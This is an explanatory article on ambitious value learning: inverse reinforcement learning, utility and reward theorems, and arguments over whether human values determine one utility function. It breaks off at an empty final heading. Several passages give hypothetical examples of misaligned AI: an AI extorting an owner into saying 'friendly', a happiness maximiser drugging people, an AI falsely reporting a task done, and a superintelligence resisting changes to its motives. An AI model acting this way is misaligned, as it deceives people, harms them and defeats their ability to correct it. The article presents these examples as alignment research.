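# Ambitious value learning: can one learned utility function guide an AI in every environment?

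## What is ambitious value learning?

Ambitious value learning is a proposal from AI safety research for deciding what a very capable AI should aim at. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, would specify the aim by inferring a utility function from human behaviour. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible history of the world a number, higher for better ones. The AI would then choose the actions that lead to the highest number on average. The proposal is ambitious because the function must be safe to maximise in every situation, including those no human has ever met, and an AI that maximises it should serve people better than they could serve themselves.

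The computer scientist Rohin Shah gave ambitious value learning its usual definition in 2018, at the start of a series of online posts that mostly argue against it. The idea predates his definition. *Ambitious Value Learning* (2019), a University of Cambridge seminar notice, called it the "traditional" research agenda of AI safety and nearly the only option for anyone who pictures an AI as pursuing long-term goals.

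### Rewards, policies and utilities

Ana walks to work every morning and decides whether to take her umbrella. The *state* is either a clear sky or a grey one, and her two *actions* are taking the umbrella and leaving it at home. Her *policy* specifies what she does in every state. She takes the umbrella when the sky is grey and leaves it at home when the sky is clear.

A *reward function* scores single steps. Suppose Ana loses 1 point for carrying the umbrella and 10 for getting soaked. On grey mornings it rains 30% of the time, so she loses 3 points on average if she leaves the umbrella at home, compared with 1 if she takes it. On clear mornings it rains 2% of the time, so she loses only 0.2 points on average by leaving it. *Expected utility* is this kind of average, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Ana's policy of taking the umbrella only on grey mornings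 has the highest expected utility of those available to her.

Adding up Ana's rewards over a year gives a total that can serve as the utility of that year. But some things people care about can't be judged from a single step. If Ana promised on Monday to lend a colleague her umbrella on Friday, then bringing it on Friday matters because of the promise, even if the sky is clear. A utility function over histories can account for the promise because it scores Monday and Friday together. A reward function that depends only on the current state and action can't, unless the description of the state includes the promise.

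### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from a record of which actions an agent took in which states, usually along with a model of how the world responds to those actions, and searches for a reward function that would explain the record. Suppose an observer knows the chances of rain but nothing about Ana's tastes, and assumes that she always chooses correctly. Let *c* be how bad it is for her to carry the umbrella and *s* how bad it is to get soaked. She takes the umbrella on grey mornings, when the chance of rain is 30%, so 0.3*s* must be greater than *c*. She leaves it on clear mornings, when the chance is 2%, so 0.02*s* must be less than *c*. Getting soaked is therefore between 3.3 and 50 times as bad as carrying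 the umbrella. Observing her at other chances of rain would narrow this range.

People sometimes forget their umbrellas, and if Ana forgot hers even once, that would contradict the assumption that she always chooses correctly. Much of the IRL literature therefore treats people as *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better actions are more likely.

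$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here *s* is the state, *Q(s,a)* is the value Ana can expect from action *a* in that state, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. She chooses at random when β = 0, and her mistakes disappear as β grows. With β = 1 and the rewards above, the formula predicts that she takes the umbrella on 88% of grey mornings and needlessly on 31% of clear ones. The algorithm searches for the rewards that make her actual choices most probable.

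The formula assumes that people's mistakes are random and become rarer as the stakes rise. It does not account for someone who makes the same mistake every time. If Ana always underestimates the chance of rain and so goes out under grey skies without an umbrella, the algorithm will infer that she does not much mind getting wet.

### From a pool of utility functions to the value learning problem

LessWrong's reference page *Value Learning* traces the suggestion that an AI should learn its values to 2011, when Daniel Dewey, in *Learning What to Value* (2011), argued against building very intelligent machines as reinforcement learners. Such a machine has the goal of maximising expected reward, which is not a human goal, so Dewey expected it to work at cross-purposes to people. The alternative was an agent that begins with a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, and revises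 the probabilities as its history of actions and observations grows. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

where *h* runs over the complete histories that might follow and *U* over the functions in the pool. The agent scores each possible future by every candidate function, and weights each score by how credible that function would be if that future came about.

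*Value learners and wireheading*, an essay on Dewey's scheme, illustrates it with a drone that has to bring its owner a sandwich, either at work or at home. Suppose the drone assigns 60% probability to the utility function that gives 1 point only for delivery to the office, and 40% to the one that gives 1 point only for delivery to the house. Flying straight to the office has an expected score of 0.6. Phoning the owner first loses 0.05 points, but the answer is right 95% of the time, so following it has an expected score of 0.9. The drone therefore phones, without needing a programmed rule about asking.

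This kind of machine may be gentler in the short run than one with a fixed goal, but it still maximises a single utility function. The inner sum in Dewey's formula depends only on *h*, so it assigns one number to every history. Shah (2018), in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, makes the general point by imagining an AI that has already taken in all the evidence there is. It will maximise the average of the remaining candidate utility functions, and if that average is wrong, its earlier uncertainty will not have helped.

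Nearly everything then depends on *P(U | h)*, the rule for what counts as evidence about values, which Dewey leaves to the designers. Katja Grace illustrates this in *Superintelligence 21* (2015) with an AI whose owner keeps calling some of its actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might learn to maximise how often it hears the word. A value learner would treat the word as evidence about something else that it pursues, and tricking the owner into saying it more often would only make that evidence less reliable. One reader objected that the word also puts examples into the training data, so a machine that tortured its owner into saying "friendly" would have generalised correctly from the data. The reply in the discussion was that extortion gains nothing if the machine treats the word as a *consequence* of the action being good. That is right, but only if the machine's rule of evidence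 already treats the word that way, and somebody has to supply that rule.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made widely known the value-loading problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue the values its makers have in mind. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) illustrates the difficulty with two goals. Programmers could probably give an AI the goal of calculating as many digits of π as possible, but a superintelligence with that goal would be unlikely to be safe. The goal of carrying out what humanity would want on full reflection might well turn out fine, but nobody knew how to code it. Timing is also a problem. *Superintelligence 20* (Grace, 2015), a set of notes on Bostrom's book, explains that an AI that is still unintelligent may be unable to represent any value worth having, while one that is already superintelligent may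 resist having its motives changed. Bostrom considers several possible solutions, including writing the values out by hand, breeding agents by artificial selection, giving the AI temporary goals until its concepts are good enough for the real ones, and value learning.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted by Grace, thought the difficulty was overblown. He argued that a machine able to manipulate people would need a good grasp of what people consider moral, and he saw no great technical obstacle to making such a machine act accordingly. Nate Soares (2015) answers this kind of argument in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by arguing that understanding a purpose does not give anyone a motive to serve it. For example, humans know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they still use contraceptives.

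Soares also explains why writing the values out by hand looks unpromising. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then building an AI to bring about as much recognised happiness as it could. The best way to do that is to manufacture enormous numbers of tiny puppets that set off the recogniser. Hibbard later accepted this criticism. The goal depends only on the number of happy-looking things, not on their size or whether they matter morally, so a powerful search will choose whatever size and moral status make the number largest. Patching the goal does not fix this, because the search moves on to the nearest option that is still allowed. If the programmers insist on real humans, the AI can drug them; if they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly.

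Nobody can write down a formal definition of what a cat looks like, but people can train a system to recognise cats in video. Soares proposes that machines learn goals in a similar way. IRL does this, and Soares counts it as one version of a machine that does what its operator means. In Soares's view, the existing versions of IRL fell short because human preferences are not only about observations. Suppose an operator asks an AI to take a friend into hiding. The AI could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and use the resources it saved to make the operator's life nicer. If the operator believes the report, this may even give them more agreeable experiences than if the AI had hidden the friend, but hardly anyone who knew the facts would choose it.

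### Shah's definition

In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah (2018) ties the proposal to what he calls the specification problem, which is how to define the behaviour people would want from an AI. Computing that behaviour, or building a machine that produces it, is a separate problem. For example, "the shortest route through every town in France" defines a route exactly but doesn't help anyone find it. Similarly, a solution to the specification problem need not help anyone compute the desired behaviour, as long as it would determine what the AI ought to do given unlimited resources.

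In ambitious value learning, the AI maximises the expected value of a utility function that is an explicit part of its design and can depend on history. Shah assumes this picture of an AI, without defending it, to see where it leads. Conceptual arguments and experience both suggest that people cannot write down a good utility function just by thinking hard, since small errors can lead to bad results. Machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis among a vast number of candidates when it has enough data, so ambitious value learning uses it to learn the function from human behaviour.

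Shah assumes that the learner has unlimited computing power and data, including data from experiments that nobody could perform. For example, it can put a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulated world, with false memories of the life that led there, and observe what they do. The learner can therefore get data on how people behave in any situation. If the utility function has to cover life on another planet in a thousand years, the learner can observe someone who believes they live there.

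Shah names three practical problems that these assumptions push aside, any of which could ruin a real system:

- An AI might start acting on its utility function before the learning has converged, while the function is still partly a guess.
- The world might change until it no longer resembles the data, at which point the function may stop being valid.
- The training process might settle on a solution that beats all its near neighbours and is still poor, either in learning the function or in finding the actions that maximise it.

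This is why Shah calls ambitious value learning a solution to the specification problem only. With unlimited computing power and data, a good utility function might be all that AI safety needs, but without them, every problem on the list returns. Assuming unlimited resources also makes for a harsh test, because any objection that remains can't be blamed on a shortage of computing power or data. At least one objection does remain, which is that a complete record of what people do may still not determine what they want. Paul Christiano has called this the easy goal inference problem.

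A reader of Shah's post had a more basic suspicion, that learning from data only moves the difficulty elsewhere. Someone still has to specify which part of the world is the person, what to do when the person is inconsistent, and which of the many goals that fit the behaviour is the right one, so "whatever this person values" is a less simple instruction than it sounds. Shah largely agreed, and replied that the next few posts would argue most of this.

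### Why copying people falls short

A system that only needed to act as well as people do would have an easier task, because it could imitate them without working out what they wanted. Shah (2019), in *What is narrow value learning?*, notes that IRL research has mostly been framed as imitation. Early algorithms tried to match the features of a demonstration, not improve on it. The usual reason for preferring IRL to copying actions directly is that it needs fewer examples and generalises a little further. One reader added that the two methods can also produce different behaviour. Suppose a person does X half the time and Y half the time, and the machine can do X but not Y. If it copies actions directly, it will try Y half the time and do it badly. If it uses IRL, it will infer that X has a decent reward and always do X.

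Even so, a machine that only imitates a person can't make better choices than that person does. If Ana underestimates the chance of rain, a perfect imitation of her gets wet as often as she does. A machine that had learned how much she dislikes getting wet could check the forecast and hand her an umbrella. To do that, it has to separate what she wants from what she does, which requires a *mistake model*, an account of how her choices go wrong, because otherwise it would treat every error she makes as a preference.

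There are two reasons to want AI systems to exceed human performance. The first is that a more capable agent could do more good if it had the right aim. The second is that, as Shah expects, if safe methods stop at human performance, economic pressure will lead people to use unsafe methods that go beyond it. The second reason seems stronger, since it applies even to people who would be content with machines no better than themselves.

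### Narrow value learning

The main alternative is called *narrow value learning*, and the two people who did most to spread the term used it differently. Shah uses it to mean producing the behaviour people want within some limited domain, without expecting that behaviour to carry over to new circumstances. The simplest form is imitation. Another is learning from people's preferences between behaviours, which can take a machine past human skill because a supervisor can often tell that something was done well without being able to do it. An algorithm that learns which foods someone likes has a very narrow domain, while one that learns a person's life goals and helps achieve them is very general. If the domain covers all possible inputs, the result looks a lot like ambitious value learning. Shah notes that the two don't match exactly, because he defined ambitious value learning by the function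 it specifies and narrow value learning by the behaviour it produces. Narrow value learning with the broadest possible domain would therefore combine ambitious value learning with a working method of carrying out what the function recommends.

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI safety researcher Christiano distinguishes two kinds of value learner by the goals they infer. An ambitious learner infers a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep acting on them if the person died tomorrow, or to rebuild the right sort of civilisation if humanity disappeared. Over months or years, it might pursue aims quite unlike any the person would have chosen because it judged that they better served the person's real wishes. A narrow learner infers the subgoals a person is already pursuing, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone or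 fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It corrects only errors that the person would recognise as errors.

Shah's definition of a narrow learner includes a machine that only copies actions, but Christiano's wording seems to exclude it because it learns no goals. When a reader raised this, Shah replied that both definitions describe the same thing, because a machine that copied people well enough to be useful would have to learn their instrumental goals.

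Christiano concedes that narrow learning may not be enough. A sufficiently clever machine will be able to make far better long-term plans than humans can, and people will eventually want to use them, which goes well beyond correcting recognisable mistakes. But he argues that short-term goals cover more than they seem to. They include instrumental goals such as "staying in effective control of the AI systems I use" and "understanding better what I want". A machine could use all its ingenuity to pursue either goal, and keep asking its users questions as circumstances change, without ever settling what the distant future should look like. Whether such continuing feedback can replace a complete utility function is a separate, large question. A machine could also help people deliberate with fewer mistakes or carry out plans too elaborate for them to manage alone.

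The ambitious learner, by contrast, has to extrapolate to matters on which people are unsure and contradict themselves from one question to the next, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, which creatures count morally, and how large a population should be. Christiano suspects that in many of these cases there is no unified "what I want" to learn.

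## Is there a single utility function to be found?

Christiano suspects that there may be no unified "what I want", and this is one of several doubts about whether the function exists. Some utility function might fit the best possible behaviour but be too unwieldy to learn. Or a compact function might exist, but human values might not determine which one it is. It is easy to prove that some function exists, and theorists have worked out exactly when it can take a compact form. Most of the disagreement is about whether human values determine a single one.

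### Every policy maximises something

People often argue that humans contradict themselves and so have no true utility function. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah replies that one can be constructed by ranking every sequence of actions the AI could carry out, picking the best, and finding a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. Nobody needs to have behaved as if they were maximising this function. It exists as long as the ranking exists, an assumption Shah finds very reasonable.

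The last step of the construction works for any behaviour. For any policy, a utility function can assign 1 to every history in which the agent has always followed the policy and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy is then certain of the highest possible score. AI Impacts makes the same point about observed behaviour in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* Whatever an agent has done, some utility function ranks that history above all others, so even a robot that twitches at random maximises a utility function in this sense.

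A reward on single steps is enough to reproduce a policy that needs no memory. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs one by assigning +1 to the action the policy prescribes and −1 to any other. For Ana, this means +1 for taking the umbrella under grey skies or leaving it under clear ones. This reward reproduces her behaviour perfectly but describes what she wants poorly. If the city builds a roof over her route, the rewards from the earlier example (−1 for carrying the umbrella, −10 for getting soaked) imply that she should leave it at home, while the +1/−1 reward still favours carrying it on every grey morning. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat the ability to combine goals with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Psychologists test for it by moving the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops going to the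 old spot, they conclude that it had a goal and not just a habit.

Proving that the utility function exists is therefore easy, and all the difficulty lies in ranking the sequences. One reader told Shah that "the best possible universe" was as obscure as "true utility function". Anyone doing the ranking would face many hard judgement calls and always worry about making a mistake by a standard nobody can describe. Shah agreed that he was speaking normatively, but maintained that some best way of making those calls exists in principle, even if it is not independent of human judgement. The construction doesn't need a full ranking, only a single sequence that no other beats, but a learner that already knew that sequence would no longer need a utility function.

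### Tasks that no step-by-step reward can express

Functions over whole histories are also hard to learn. Suppose a delivery robot alternates between a street and a bridge, and drives on the left or the right in each place. A reward function that depends only on the place and the side has four entries. A utility function over 30-step histories may need a separate entry for each of the 2³⁰ (about a billion) histories. Researchers therefore prefer *Markov* reward functions, which depend only on the current step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that maximising the expected sum of a reward signal captures everything we mean by goals and purposes.

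Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no Markov reward function. Suppose the robot may drive on either side, provided it uses the same side in both places. Two policies are acceptable, left–left (LL) and right–right (RR), and two are not, LR and RL. Let *f(x)* be the total reward the robot collects on the street by driving on side *x*, and *g(y)* the total it collects on the bridge by driving on side *y*, with any discount for later rewards already included. The robot alternates between the two places whatever it does, so the value of a policy is *f(x) + g(y)*, and

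$$V(LL) + V(RR) = f(L) + g(L) + f(R) + g(R) = V(LR) + V(RL)$$

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left-hand side would have to be larger than the right-hand side. It never is, so no choice of the four rewards works. The robot receives the reward for driving on the left on the bridge whether or not it kept left on the street.

Abel and colleagues use a version of this task in which the agent must take a *different* action in each state. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns one task into the other. Their version has no Markov reward, regardless of the discount rate or how actions lead from one state to the next. With a Markov reward, an agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without losing value at any step. Any such path between the acceptable policies, LL and RR, goes through LR or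 RL, so one of these unacceptable policies must be at least as good as an acceptable one.

These tasks are not rare. Another is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, which has four acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues wrote an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function if one exists and otherwise reports that none does. They ran it on batches of 200 random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every batch, some tasks had no suitable reward function, and the share of tasks that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

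Another of their theorems shows that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them. A designer who is unsure which of these environments the agent will meet may therefore be unable to write one reward function in advance that will work.

None of this refutes ambitious value learning, because Shah's definition lets the utility function depend on history. If the robot's state includes the side it used last, a reward of +1 for staying on that side solves the problem. But the learner must then learn which parts of the past matter. Abel and colleagues also doubt that rewards over whole histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

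### The conditions for a utility function

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between lotteries that produce different histories with given probabilities. They start from four axioms that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made famous:

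- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, then some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

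Preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the person does. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are when temperature is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A utility of 7 therefore means nothing by itself. Abel and Ho conclude that two utility functions mean the same thing when they represent the same preferences.

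A history-dependent reward follows at once. Let the reward for each step be the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from the arbitrary starting value. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. In terms of utility, it requires that for any two histories A and B and any opening step *t*,

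$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

where *t · A* is the history A with step *t* added at the front and γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1. An opening step may shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse it. The robot's task breaks this rule. After driving on the left on the street, the left side of the bridge is better, and after driving on the right, the right side is. Bowling and colleagues proved that the five axioms are necessary and sufficient, and formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

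Human values may not obey the axioms. Psychologists have shown many times that human choices violate them. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person with orderly goals may still choose badly. That seems right, but some goals violate an axiom even when someone states them carefully. Suppose a taxi company wants as many trips as possible while keeping the expected risk of an accident below 1% a day. Reckless driving gives 20 trips at a risk of 1.5%, and careful driving gives 12 at 0.5%, so the company prefers careful driving. Now suppose a coin flip decides each morning whether the taxi stays in the garage. The risks fall to 0.75% and 0.25%, both within the limit, and the company prefers reckless driving because it averages 10 trips instead of 6. The coin flip applies equally to both plans, so this reversal violates independence.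 Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure. Such examples are weaker evidence against the axioms than they seem. Few people would think that a coin flip makes reckless driving acceptable, so the limit was probably a crude statement of what the company wanted.

Attitudes to risk are harder to dismiss. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the independence axiom rules out some risk-sensitive goals, including the Allais paradox, a common pattern of choices in which people accept a lower expected payoff in return for certainty. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines risk-sensitive goals and goals that combine several objectives.

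Continuity fails for anyone who gives one value absolute priority. The philosopher James Griffin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, calls this trumping, where any amount of A, however small, is worth more than any amount of B. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on an old result that without continuity, utility becomes a list of numbers compared the way a dictionary orders words, so the second number matters only when the first is tied. An AI could maximise such a list, and the resulting policies keep many convenient properties of ordinary ones. But if safety came first and every action changed the chance of an accident by even a billionth, exact ties would almost never occur and the AI would in effect ignore everything else.

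### Values without a common measure

Completeness is the most disputed axiom. Philosophers call values such as liberty and equality *incommensurable* if no common measure covers both, and call two options *incomparable* if neither is at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between studying to become a lawyer or a philosopher.

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that many basic human values are incommensurable, and Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, uses this to argue against value learning. A utility function puts all histories in one order. If human values contain no such order, the function has to weight conflicting values arbitrarily, switch between orderings and become inconsistent, or leave some values out. Spizzirri's example is a content moderation system that must balance free expression, safety, cultural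 sensitivity and accuracy. More data about users would not reveal the correct weights because, on Berlin's view, there are none. Being uncertain about which utility function a person has, as in Dewey's scheme, does not help either. Every candidate function in the pool is a complete ordering, so the scheme cannot represent doubt about whether the person has a utility function at all.

The philosopher Ruth Chang, interviewed in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), proposes that two options can be *on a par*, as well as better, worse or equal. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, Chang is leading a project to build this idea into AI decision-making. A well-known argument for a fourth relation uses small improvements. Suppose Ana thinks neither a legal career nor a philosophical one is better. If they were equal, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would make law the better choice.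 But Ana still wouldn't say law was better, so the two careers were not equal.

Raleigh objects in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that the argument works only for someone who already trusts transitivity more than completeness. Someone who trusts completeness more can use the same case to reject transitivity. On this reading, Ana is indifferent between law and philosophy, and also between better-paid law and philosophy, but prefers better-paid law to law, so her preferences are not transitive. This is a good defense of completeness, but a utility function needs both axioms, so if Ana's attitudes are as described and she isn't making a mistake, no utility function represents them.

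The standard engineering answer is to keep several utility functions and count one option as better than another only when all of them agree. That leaves a set of options, the Pareto frontier, in which improving on one value means losing on another. Spizzirri replies that the AI still has to act, and picking one option from the frontier requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human to consult every time. People might have preferences about how to settle such conflicts, but Spizzirri counts those as further values, which can conflict in turn.

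The need for an arbitrary choice is a weaker objection than it sounds. If two careers really are on a par for Ana, neither choice is an error. A single utility function can fill the gaps in her preferences without contradicting any she has, and maximising it will never lead to an option she considers worse than another available one. But a learner may treat the careers as on a par when Ana can't choose only because she doesn't know what lawyers do all day. A powerful AI with fixed weights would also settle close cases the same way everywhere, so if its function happened to put security slightly ahead of liberty in such cases, it would choose security in all of them.

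Pooling people's preferences can also create a cycle, even if each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose three people rank three answers as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two thirds prefer answer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same proportions to show that no single reward function can fit all three comparisons. Under the Boltzmann-rational formula with β = 1, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps would have to add up to about 2.08. But in any reward function they add up to zero, because the cycle ends at the answer where it started. Adding up individual utilities instead of votes avoids the cycle, but each person's utility function has an arbitrary unit, and preferences alone don't determine how to convert one person's unit into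 another's.

### Values that depend on experience

The cryptographer Wei Dai objected that the false memories in Shah's simulated worlds would change the values the learner is trying to measure. Someone with different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so choices from many simulated lives would not combine into one complete and consistent function. If Ana remembers growing up on a farm on another planet, her choices may be evidence of the farmer's values rather than her own.

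Shah's answer was to start from the present person. The learner keeps all of Ana's real memories and adds simulated experiences only from today onwards, so everything up to now counts as part of her. It then observes what today's Ana would do after ten years on another planet, rather than what somebody born there would do. Shah conceded that the objection would be fatal in a stronger form, in which different experiences always produce a different person with different values. Every plan in which an AI maximises expected utility would then fail, including this one.

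Starting from the present removes the invented childhoods, but today's Ana still has many possible futures. Her eventual life goals may depend on which of two convincing moral arguments she happens to hear. Shah thought this broadly correct. Lukas, another participant, was less alarmed. He hoped that hearing arguments in a different order would rarely make the things he now considers most important unimportant to him, at least if nobody was trying to manipulate him. This is an empirical question, and neither side offered evidence. If Lukas is right, Ana's possible future selves would agree on most things that matter, and a utility function learned from any of them might work. Otherwise, somebody has to choose which future self to learn from.

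Dai suggested that the learner first find out how Ana wants her life to go while she works out her values, and then learn the full function only from lives of that kind. Whether such reflection can define the function is a separate question. Shah pointed out that the proposal contains a mistake model in which people may be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go. Dai replied that he was almost certainly wrong about how he wanted his own life to go, too. The starting date is also arbitrary, and Shah suspected some people would complain about that. A function learned from Ana at 20 may differ from one learned at 50, and an AI that maximised the earlier function would have no reason to take her later views into account.

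### Unfamiliar situations and discarded concepts

Even if we settle on one person at one date, some futures may raise questions that the person's values don't answer. Spizzirri gives the example of consent. Today an assistant that asks for explicit approval has, for most purposes, obtained consent. Suppose later assistants build such strong rapport with their users that the users approve things they would otherwise never accept. Their approval would be explicit, but they would not be free from manipulation. Past behaviour gives little guidance about whether people valued explicit approval or freedom from manipulation, because the two usually went together. Spizzirri concludes that any fixed encoding of values will fit badly with the world its use creates, and favours specifications that stay open to revision.

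A learner may be able to work out answers to some of these questions. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, by de Font-Reaulx, starts from the fact that people care about far more than they can show in their actions, so an AI must predict the rest from a limited sample. He argues that human values have a generative structure. If people value approval because they value running their own lives, for instance, a learner that knows this can infer that manipulated approval is worth little. This works for values that serve other values, but it is less promising where there is no deeper value to appeal to. Whether a perfect copy of Ana would be Ana may be such a case, since a person's memories have never yet existed apart from their body. A moral realist, who believes in objective moral facts, could say that the answer exists whether or not anyone's values contain it. Spizzirri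 accepts that this would make the problem one of estimation, but realists disagree about what the facts are, and nobody knows how to check an estimate.

Values can also refer to things that people can't see, or that don't exist. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, argues that human values depend on *latent variables*, the parts of a person's model of the world that they infer instead of observing directly. For example, an AI might try to learn Ana's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank the worlds. In one of them, a genocide is taking place in a country she has barely heard of. Because the pictures don't show it, she ranks that world equal to an otherwise similar one without the genocide, even though she cares whether the genocide is happening and would much prefer the second world.

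An AI with a better model of the world could try to look up the fact for her. That works if her concepts match something in the AI's model, but sometimes they won't. Suppose Ana's neighbour leaves food out every evening for the spirits of her ancestors, and her utility function gives a high score to histories in which the spirits are content. An AI whose model contains no spirits can't calculate that score. The researcher Peter de Blanc called this kind of problem an *ontological crisis*, which happens when an agent replaces its model of the world and finds that its goal has no clear meaning in the new one. Allowing incomplete preferences doesn't help, because even a partial ranking of the spirits' moods would refer to spirits that aren't in the AI's model.

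The best reply is that people get through such changes fairly often. Scientists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric, but they still wanted warm houses after abandoning the theory, because warmth had an obvious counterpart in the new physics. The neighbour's case is harder, because she might give up the custom, keep it in memory of her family, or decide that gratitude was the point all along. Her choice would have to depend on her other values, so the learner needs to know how she would want to translate her old concepts into new ones. With Shah's unlimited data, it could tell a simulated neighbour that there are no spirits and observe what she did. But her reaction might depend on who told her and how, so Dai's problem applies here too.

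### Settling for an adequate function

Shah's most general reply is that the function need not be perfect. An imperfect function only makes the AI's behavior less than optimal, and the loss may be very slight. Gaps in human values even widen the range of acceptable functions, because a learned function only has to be close to *one* of the utility functions that fit the person's preferences.

A short calculation shows what "close" has to mean. Let *U* be an acceptable utility function and *V* the learned one, and suppose that their scores never differ by more than ε on any history. Let *v* be the plan that is best according to *V*, and *u* the plan that is best according to *U*, where the score of a plan is its expected utility. Then

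$$U(v) \ge V(v) - \varepsilon \ge V(u) - \varepsilon \ge U(u) - 2\varepsilon$$

An AI that maximises *V* therefore loses at most 2ε compared with the best it could have done. If ε is small, Shah's optimism is justified, and disputes about whether *V* is the "true" function hardly matter. But the guarantee requires the two functions to agree closely on *every* history the AI could bring about, not just on average. Suppose *V* matches *U* except on one worthless history, which *V* mistakenly scores highest. An AI that maximises *V* will produce that history if it can.

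## Why does complete knowledge of behaviour not reveal what people want?

Ambitious value learning tries to approximate an acceptable utility function on every history, using human behaviour as evidence. Christiano asked what a learner could infer if it had all of this evidence. In his *easy goal inference problem*, the learner has a lookup table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. It must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The problem is called easy because every practical obstacle has been removed, but Christiano considered it wide open, even for a person who makes only simple decisions in a toy world.

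### Perfect prediction gives imitation

Machine learning usually judges a model by how well it predicts, and the table already predicts Ana's behaviour perfectly. But with the table alone, an AI could only imitate her, including her mistakes. Christiano writes that a perfectly accurate model leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than Ana, the AI needs a mistake model, and the table doesn't show which entries are mistakes.

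A crude model of human mistakes is good enough in narrow domains. For example, someone driving from one town to another mostly does the right thing, with small random errors. Christiano doubts that such a model works for designing a city or running a company. He expects a full account of how people fall short of their goals to be no easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour, and we can at least test the complete model by checking its predictions. Asking what the brain is really optimising doesn't help much either, because the most principled answer is probably reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by human values.

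Christiano was interested in the problem because he thought ordinary progress in AI would probably produce good predictions of human behaviour and good imitations of experts, and he wanted to know what would still be missing.

### Ambiguities that economists already knew

Economists who estimate preferences from choices have worked on a milder form of this problem for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of their methods and of IRL, calls it the identification problem. If Ana is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, then

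$$\log \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

so her choices reveal only the differences between the values of her actions. She takes the umbrella on 88% of grey mornings, which makes the difference 2 points. The values could be −1 and −3, as in the original example, or 99 and 97. One reward function always fits: score each action by the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. For Ana this gives about −0.13 for taking the umbrella and −2.13 for leaving it, and it reproduces her choices exactly without any information about rain.

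If the observer doesn't know β, the size of the difference is uncertain too. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains that behaviour depends only on the product of reliability and value, so a reliable chooser with little at stake looks exactly like an erratic chooser with a great deal at stake. Ana's 88% fits a difference of 2 points with β = 1 just as well as a difference of 20 points with β = 0.1.

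Some of these ambiguities are harmless, because the zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. Others arise because the observer has seen only one environment, and they shrink if the observer can watch an optimal agent in enough different ones. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified another kind, which arises when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. Watching the person in more environments may not reduce this ambiguity at all.

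### Planners and rewards

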